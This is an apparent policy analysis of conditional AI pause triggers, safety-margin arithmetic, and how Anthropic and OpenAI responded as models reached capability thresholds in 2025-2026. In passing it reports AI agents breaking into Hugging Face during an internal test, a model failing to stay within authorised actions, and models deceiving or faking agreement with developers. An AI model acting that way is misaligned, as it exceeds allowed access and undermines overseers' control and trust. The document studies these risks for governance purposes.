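It is easy to count post-training enhancements twice. Researchers usually estimate g from the scores of successive models, which already include the fine-tuning and scaffolding available when each model came out. A better scaffold that appears between two tests is therefore already counted in g, and only one that appears after the stop belongs in P. If a scaffold existed at the time of the test but the testers didn't use it, it belongs in E. Only the part of a breakthrough that exceeds the trend counts towards J.

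Suppose time horizons double every four months, tests are six months apart and a stop takes one month. Suppose also that the elicitation gap and the gains after the stop are each worth one doubling, and that there is no jump. The margin must then exceed

(6 + 1)/4 + 1 + 1 = 3.75 doublings

which is a factor of about 13. With METR's faster estimate of a doubling every 89 days, the same delays require 4.4 doublings, or a factor of about 21. These inputs are illustrations. The growth rates are close to published estimates, and one month is a middling figure for the measured lags, but nobody has measured E or P well enough to say that one doubling is right.

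Changing one or two assumptions can make the margin much larger or smaller:

| Change to the first example | Doublings needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 13 times |
| Horizons double every 89 days | 4.4 | 21 times |
| Horizons double every two months | 5.5 | 45 times |
| A jump of one doubling | 4.75 | 27 times |
| Stopping takes two years | 9.5 | 720 times |
| Tests every month | 2.5 | 6 times |
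| Growth at half speed | 2.9 | 7 times |
| Tests every month, half the elicitation gap, no gains after the stop | 1 | 2 times |

The two-year row describes the situation Grace fears. If a halt requires negotiating a treaty after the alarm, no realistic trigger is low enough. Defenders of triggers would need to aim for the last row, which requires testers who can test thoroughly every month, weights that nobody can steal, and a halt that covers post-training as well as new models.

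More frequent testing can reduce the required margin only so far. Even if testing were continuous and stopping were instant, the first example would still need a factor of four to cover the elicitation gap and later gains. A company with weak tests or poor security should probably improve those before testing every week.

Anthropic originally set a fourfold testing interval and a sixfold safety margin, both measured in effective compute. This leaves a factor of 1.5, or only 0.6 doublings, for everything else. If the elicitation gap and later gains were each worth a doubling of effective compute, together they would need a factor of four. The company would then have to test after every 1.5-fold increase and stop instantly, or widen its margin to more than 16-fold. The commenter who had helped draft its testing method called the fourfold interval a fair target for criticism, since a model might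 "blow past the intended capability limits" between tests.

The factor of 1.5 assumes the worst case, in which a large training run adds the whole fourfold increase between two tests. Ordinary progress uses up less of the margin. In an example in its current policy, Anthropic assumes that effective compute grows ninefold a year, or 1.7-fold in three months, which would leave a factor of about 3.5. If tests were six months apart, effective compute would grow threefold between them, leaving a factor of two.

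If progress in the same example doubles in speed, effective compute grows 81-fold a year, or ninefold in six months, which exceeds the sixfold margin. A rule tied to effective compute would still require a test after less than four months, but a six-monthly test would come too late even if everything else worked. A company that tests by the calendar therefore has to shorten the interval whenever progress speeds up. Davidson similarly argues that companies may need to test more often as AI accelerates research.

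The condition also assumes a known danger level, but nobody knows where that level is, and estimates for rare catastrophes can be wrong by a large factor. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) recommends margins that allow for uncertainty about both the risk and the effect of safeguards, and erring on the side of safety when data are scarce. If experts' estimates of the danger level differ by a factor of four, a developer that wants to satisfy the most worried of them has to add two doublings to the formula's result.

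Jumps in capability are the hardest term to estimate. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale". A developer can allow for a jump of any size, but each doubling in capability it allows for halves the level at which the trigger has to go off.

### When the trigger is below today's models

A wide enough safety margin can put the trigger below the capabilities of models that already exist. The conditional pause would then take effect immediately, and its supporters would no longer disagree about timing with people who want a pause now.

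Whether this has happened depends on the danger. Suppose the danger level for hacking is an attack that would take a human expert 20 hours, like AISI's simulated network takeover. The trigger would be at about an hour and a half with the factor of 13 from the first example, and at ten hours with the factor of two. The best models were already completing hacking tasks of about 14 hours at AISI's larger token budget, so both triggers would have gone off.

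Automated AI research leaves more room for a safety margin. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon on software tasks was too short for the catastrophic risks it was considering, and the danger level might be much higher. If the best models can now do tasks of about 40 hours, a trigger set at one-thirteenth of the danger level is still ahead of them only if the danger begins above roughly 540 hours, or more than 13 weeks of full-time work. For a trigger set at half the danger level, the danger would only have to begin above 80 hours. If it begins between those two figures, a company that tests monthly and protects its weights well could still be below its trigger, while a slower company with the same model should already have stopped.

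Some people on the pause side propose retroactive if-then commitments. Developers would ask what a cautious person would have written in 2020, before AI development was profitable, and act as though they had promised it. Such a person might well have demanded a pause if models ever seemed to deceive people or fake agreement with their developers' aims. Models have since done this or come close to it. On this view, the right time to stop is when a model looks potentially dangerous, so developers don't need to settle whether it truly crossed the line.

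This is a good check on companies that move thresholds as models approach them. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic clarified that its research threshold meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity, which is a less demanding standard. Anthropic said the new wording didn't significantly change the policy, but a reader who took the old wording to mean productivity would have expected an earlier alarm.

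The retroactive test is less convincing as a rule for when to halt. People in 2020 knew very little about how today's models would work, and some thresholds they might have chosen, such as passing a difficult biology exam, would have been poor signs of danger. The test works best for thresholds whose purpose is still valid, where the only new argument for moving them is that models have reached them.

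Defenders of triggers have three main replies to the dilemma, and each involves doing something short of a full halt.

One proposal is to grade the response. A very low trigger might only require more frequent tests. The next could tighten security and limit how far staff rely on the model for research, and only the highest would stop development. Existing models could then be past the first two triggers without development having to stop. This is sensible as long as the milder steps reduce the danger. If a company responds to each alarm with just another test and a longer report, grading only postpones the decision that the safety margin was supposed to allow time for.

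The second reply is to test more often. Testing monthly instead of every six months reduces the margin in the first example from 13 to about 6, so the trigger can be more than twice as high. Full tests every month would be expensive, and Anthropic found three months too short to do them well. A developer would probably need a small set of reliable automated tests to run between the full ones.

The third reply is to slow down near the trigger. Christiano suggested that governments limit how fast the effective compute of frontier models can grow, to reduce the risk of surprises. Davidson would have each company work out how fast it can safely improve its models and promise not to go faster unless a less cautious competitor would otherwise overtake it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible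 and undesirable", but proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Halving the growth rate in the first example reduces the margin from 13 to about 7. Slowing down is also easier to justify than stopping, because work continues and researchers can study each model for longer before the next one arrives. But it helps only if the limit covers the main source of progress. A limit on training computation would have little effect on a company whose models improve mainly through better algorithms. An exception for companies that fall behind a competitor could also allow several of them to speed up at once.

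### The cost of false alarms

An early trigger will often stop work on models that aren't dangerous. This usually isn't a mistake, because the margin protects against cases where testers are late or wrong. In the first example, the trigger is 3.75 doublings below the danger level, a gap that models take 15 months to cover at the assumed growth rate. If testers catch a model straight away and have missed nothing, the company halts more than a year before it had to.

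A false alarm in the narrower sense happens when a test is positive but the model hasn't reached even the trigger. More frequent tests make this more likely. Suppose a company tests for five abilities and each test has a 2% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 18% with tests every six months and about 70% with monthly tests. If the company requires a second positive result before it halts, the monthly figure falls to about 2%, but only if the two errors are independent, and a badly designed test will probably give the same wrong answer twice.

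The number of false alarms worth accepting depends on the harm at stake. Karnofsky's standard is that a safeguard should prevent more expected damage than it costs, including the cost of delaying useful applications. Suppose a one-month halt costs $2 billion and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would otherwise follow a real alarm. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the halt is worthwhile when at least one alarm in 25 is real. If it would cost $10 trillion, which is plausible for an engineered pandemic, one in 2,500 is enough. The $2 billion figure is invented, but it would have to be far higher to change the conclusion about pandemics.

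This calculation treats every alarm as a separate event, but false alarms affect how people respond to later ones. After three halts over harmless models, managers will be slower to order a fourth, and they may raise the trigger instead. Customers and investors may leave for a company that tests less carefully. Anthropic gave a similar reason for making its promises depend on competitors. If cautious companies pause and others don't, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The argument is strongest for long halts and for rivals that are close behind. It is much weaker for a pause of a few days to check a result, which hardly affects anyone's position in the market.

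A developer can accept many more false alarms if the first response is short and causes little disruption. It could stop training and limit access to the model to a few staff for a week while testers repeat the test, then resume unless the repeat confirms the result. But under that rule the developer would also resume if the testers couldn't reach a conclusion within the week, which would in effect clear the model. Requiring testers to show that the alarm was false before work resumes would avoid this, but some pauses would then last much longer than a week.

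## What happened when models reached the thresholds

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that several of their models had reached a published threshold, or that they could no longer rule this out. People who want an immediate halt predict that such warnings will come late, while defenders of triggers predict that they will come early and that companies will stop wherever their safeguards aren't ready. The defenders need to be right on both counts, because an early warning is little use if nobody acts on it.

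### Claude Opus 4

A capability threshold first triggered stronger safeguards in May 2025, when Anthropic applied its third safety level, ASL-3. This is a set of safeguards for models that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a catastrophic weapon. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required its testers to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance. If they couldn't show this, the safeguards applied.

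Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, didn't need ASL-3, but thought that one of the next models might. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the company then began preparing the safeguards, and that it released Opus 4 with them as a precaution because it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 22 May.

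The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI programs that check requests and answers and block a narrow class of weapons information. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. To protect the weights, it required two people to approve access to them and limited how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, which gives the company a chance to notice.

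No halt was required, because an if-then commitment calls for a delay only when the safeguards aren't ready, and none occurred. Anthropic had started early enough to have the safeguards ready. It also kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that the model didn't need them. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards were still in place and that it had kept improving them.

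### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's first case, in July 2025, was similar. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as High in biology. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in hacking, the first model it had launched at that level in that category. Both decisions were precautions, and OpenAI released both models with extra safeguards.

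GPT-6 Astra came closer to causing a halt. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached Critical, OpenAI's top level, in hacking. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. Under OpenAI's first framework, a critical risk that remained after safeguards would have stopped further development. OpenAI evidently judged that its safeguards were good enough to go ahead.

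| Model | Alarm | Had anyone shown the ability? | Response | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic couldn't rule out its weapons threshold | No | Classifiers and tighter security | Nothing |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High in biology | No | Extra safeguards | Nothing |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High in hacking | Not conclusively | Extra safeguards | Nothing |
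| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | "Cannot rule out" Critical in hacking, then Critical | Partly, by another OpenAI model | Limited release | Some internal work |

Whether the hacking alarms were early depends on which one counts. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, five months after the High alarm in February and almost four weeks before the warning about Astra. A single break-in doesn't prove that a model has reached Critical, and a research model other than Astra did most of the damage. But if the danger begins when AI agents can break into a real company unaided, only the February alarm was in time.

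That alarm didn't prevent the attack because OpenAI had responded to it with safeguards on a product, while the attack came from a research model in an internal test. A trigger can fire months early and still fail to prevent harm if the response covers the wrong activity.

The two levels were also reached close together, with just under seven months between the High alarm and the Critical designation. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking, which makes the gap about one and a half doublings. The first worked example of a safety margin required 3.75. Both dates reflect caution as well as ability, so the true gap could be longer or shorter. Still, a company that waited for the High alarm before starting on the safeguards for Critical would have had about seven months to build them.

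### Whether the biology alarms were early

When Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent triggered their developers' capability thresholds, nobody had shown that either model could help an amateur make a weapon. The best later evidence comes from a randomised trial of 153 novices doing laboratory work, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Of the participants given access to mid-2025 AI models, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those who worked without them.

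At first sight, the trial shows that the alarms were early. If the models of that period didn't help novices in the laboratory, they were still below the danger level, and the companies had added safeguards before any were needed. A large benefit would have meant the alarms were late, but the trial found no sign of one.

But with groups of about equal size, those percentages are roughly four people against five. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from nine percentage points worse with a model to six points better. Even if the models had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. The success rate for people with a model could have been as high as about 13%, so the trial doesn't quite exclude the 10% chance that Karnofsky suggested as a possible danger level. The trial does make a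 very large benefit unlikely, particularly since this task is easier than making and releasing a weapon.

The trial also can't show how far ahead of the danger the alarms were. A model two years of progress below the danger level could produce the same result as a model two months below it. A company would have to repeat the trial with successive models to measure the distance.

The trial's results also came late, about nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4, and by then the company had released Opus 4.6. Anthropic, which supported the trial, says such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the 2026 models, which may help novices much more than the models it tested. Anthropic calls biology a "zone of ambiguity" because its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue convincingly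 that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either.

This uncertainty matters less for the threshold that Anthropic has already treated as crossed than for the next one, because the safeguards already in place stay there as the models improve. The next threshold concerns well-funded teams trying to develop a new weapon, and a trial with novices couldn't show whether a model had reached it.

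In biology, weak evidence supports the first half of what the defenders of triggers predicted. The companies could act before anyone had shown that the danger was real because they treated uncertainty as a reason to respond.

### The incentive not to declare a crossing

In all of these cases the company decided for itself whether its model had crossed the threshold, and it also had to bear the consequences of responding. Declaring a crossing is easy if the response disrupts little, even when the evidence is unclear. But if the response means stopping work for a year, managers have good reason to order another test or argue that the threshold was badly worded, which can delay the declaration even if nobody lies.

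*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic's earlier policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached its higher thresholds. Doing so would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund warn that this incentive could give outsiders a misleading picture of the risk.

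Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy, says he himself felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. People generally understood the old policy to require security against state-backed thieves for the next level of models. The company might well have such models within about two years, and he saw no way to achieve that security by then without pausing development or slowing it almost as much. He doesn't think the company reached any unreasonable conclusions, but he is not a neutral judge of that.

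On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, which is the ability to do a junior researcher's work. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Similar uncertainty about Opus 4 had been enough for the company to apply stronger safeguards.

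The company partly responded as if the model had crossed the threshold. It published a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and if the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to make a fuller argument on much the same subject. So its refusal to declare a crossing doesn't prove that anyone was avoiding the consequences.

The alarms fit the incentive explanation fairly well. The three that came before any clear proof led to safeguards the companies could manage, and Anthropic didn't declare any threshold whose required safeguards it considered unachievable. But those thresholds are also higher, and the models may not have reached them. Astra is evidence against the explanation, because OpenAI declared its top level even though this restricted an important product. However, OpenAI made that declaration shortly after its agents had attacked another company,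 when the danger would have been difficult to deny.

A company that must halt for a year after declaring that a model has crossed a threshold will look hard for reasons not to declare it. A less disruptive response would make companies more willing to declare a crossing, but it may also do little about the danger.

Outside reviewers could reduce the problem, because they don't lose money when a model fails. A short first pause that doesn't commit the company to a long one could also help. Neither removes the problem entirely as long as everyone knows a long halt may follow.

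### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after the statement about Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had still promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards, including protection of model weights against state-backed thieves, are now recommendations for the industry.

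The company has replaced its general promise to pause with a promise to delay when it is clearly ahead. If all competitors with comparable models can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk, it also promises to delay until it is at least as careful as they are. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That may be the most likely situation, and supporters of a pause would say it is when a halt is most needed.

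Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that pausing alone would be dangerous if careless rivals carried on, but admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company therefore gave up the promise before any threshold had forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its word. No capability trigger requiring a long halt is known to have been met while the promise behind it was still in force, so we can't tell from the record whether a company would have kept such a promise.

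The old promise always had exceptions. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and adds to them if other developers are careful or if it is well ahead.

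#### The defence

Karnofsky says he wanted these policies to make companies work harder on safeguards, show governments which rules were practical, and build agreement about the risks. He says he never meant them to produce a substantial voluntary pause. He considers the safeguards aim a partial success, because Anthropic made its models harder to jailbreak than it would have without the policy. He thinks commitments work best when the goal is ambitious but achievable.

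He argues against pausing alone mainly because the evidence is ambiguous. A company may become unable to show that the risk is low long before it can persuade anyone else that the risk is high. If it paused then, he expects that governments would think it was overreacting and that rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He can imagine circumstances in which one company would be right to pause, but doubts that anybody can define them in advance.

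This argument identifies a weakness in any plan that relies on one company's alarm to bring about a wider halt. A safety margin is meant to trigger the alarm before the danger is obvious, when the alarm will convince the fewest people. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but by its own account, its uncertainty about whether models had crossed the threshold made its case weak. The argument is about persuasion and competition, so it doesn't show that the old trigger was set at the wrong level of risk.

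#### The criticism

thezvi accepts that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but argues that Anthropic broke commitments on which people had relied. Employees had used the policy to answer critics, and the company had benefited from the impression that it was binding. Hubinger, for example, told a critic in 2023 that the conditions under which Anthropic would pause were very clear. He had also predicted a substantial chance that the policy would at some point force the company to pause. By the time version 3.0 came out, a prediction market on that question stood at about 0%.

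Some Anthropic employees concede part of this. Drake Thomas, whom thezvi quotes, wrote that statements from 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound far more rigid than they turned out to be, and that this reflected poor judgement. He also said staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. Four months later, the company published version 2.2, which still contained the old promise.

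Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, partly agrees with both sides. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people should still hold the company responsible for promising it. This seems fair. It also means that critics and defenders of the change largely agree that one company's promise to stop for a long time, while its rivals carry on, was unlikely to hold.

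According to thezvi, Painter had a different worry, that without binary thresholds, danger could grow gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. The reports Anthropic now publishes every few months may describe such growth accurately, but someone still has to decide when it has gone too far.

Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They think a public pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a promise it wouldn't keep. They value the new reports for covering some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still object that the company sets its own goals and assesses its own work, and that it must commission outside reviews only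 in narrow circumstances.

They also fear that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return. If that happens, governments will have even less reason to count on a voluntary halt. Version 3.0 at least gives governments warning that the company that went furthest in promising to stop won't stop alone in a close race.

### Requirements that changed as models approached them

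Version 3.0 was the largest of several changes that Anthropic made before a requirement applied to one of its models. In 2023, one of its triggers for stronger safeguards was a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, which had been central to the early debate about triggers. In October 2024, Anthropic made this ability a checkpoint that would lead only to more tests and faster preparation. It said that it had chosen the trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought this level of ability needed ASL-3 safeguards.

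Anthropic also dropped a promise to define its fourth safety level publicly, saying that thresholds don't fall naturally into numbered levels. It did so about seven weeks before it released Opus 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company had promised to provide the definition by the time of that release, but the policy then in force didn't contain one.

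Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard even closer to the release, on 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced the safeguards. Until then, the only insiders the safeguards did not have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. After the change, they no longer had to stop any sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who decides to steal the weights.

Anthropic's reason was that it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thought a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. Few employees would be able to steal the weights anyway. The argument has some force, but one capable employee is enough to steal a model, and if that person published it, anyone could use it without the classifiers. The reason also looks less convincing because Anthropic announced it a week before it would have had to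 meet the stricter standard.

Version 3.0 then removed the lower research threshold, which had become hard to rule out for Opus 4.6. According to Williams and Freund, the single threshold that replaced it was about as high as the old upper one. In July, Anthropic added that AI could speed up research dramatically without crossing this threshold if other factors slowed progress by as much.

The threshold for new weapons became harder to reach in one way and easier in another. In February 2026, it covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support. Since May, a model has had to be able to replace the rare specialist a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. A model that was very helpful but couldn't replace that specialist could have crossed the February threshold but not the May one. However, the February threshold covered only weapons that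 could do far more damage than Covid, while the May one includes weapons that could do about as much.

thezvi concludes that requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". The timing supports this, but it would also look much the same if the company had simply been learning. People find the faults in a threshold when they try to apply it, which happens as models get close. Anthropic also added some requirements over the same period, including a new weapons threshold in March 2025 and a category for sabotage by AI systems in version 3.0.

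Outsiders can't tell from the wording alone which explanation is right. The question would matter less if a company applied any looser requirement only to the model after the next one. The company could still correct its mistakes, but it couldn't loosen a requirement to help a nearly finished model.

### What did stop

Companies stopped some work in 2026, but mostly because of how their models had behaved. The clearest examples are the pauses in training and testing after the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere. OpenAI's pause of some internal work on Astra came closest to a halt triggered by capability alone, since it followed the announcement that the company couldn't rule out a Critical capability level. But OpenAI was also tightening its controls after the Hugging Face attack, so the causes are hard to separate.

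In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI based its decision on the model's behaviour, so a rule that considered only the model's abilities could have allowed the release.

This case complicates Hubinger's view that tests can show what a model could do but not yet what it would do. Good behaviour in a test proves little, because the model may have recognised the test, but bad behaviour shows that the model will do such things in at least some circumstances. Developers can therefore use tests of behaviour as a trigger for stopping even if they can't use them to show that a model is safe.

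The stop applied only to the release of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. By 1 December, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved AISI's hardest simulated attack. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have protected the people who would have used it, but it did not stop OpenAI's models from getting better at hacking.

Anthropic declared in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on the models it expected to have. Defenders of triggers want declarations to come early like this, but Anthropic made this one only after removing the automatic pause. This fits the argument that companies report a crossing more readily when the consequences for them are smaller, though one case can't establish it, and the models had also improved in the meantime. Under the policy in force a year earlier, reaching roughly this threshold would have required Anthropic to provide much stronger safeguards,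 pause, or openly use its exception for cases where competitors were careless.
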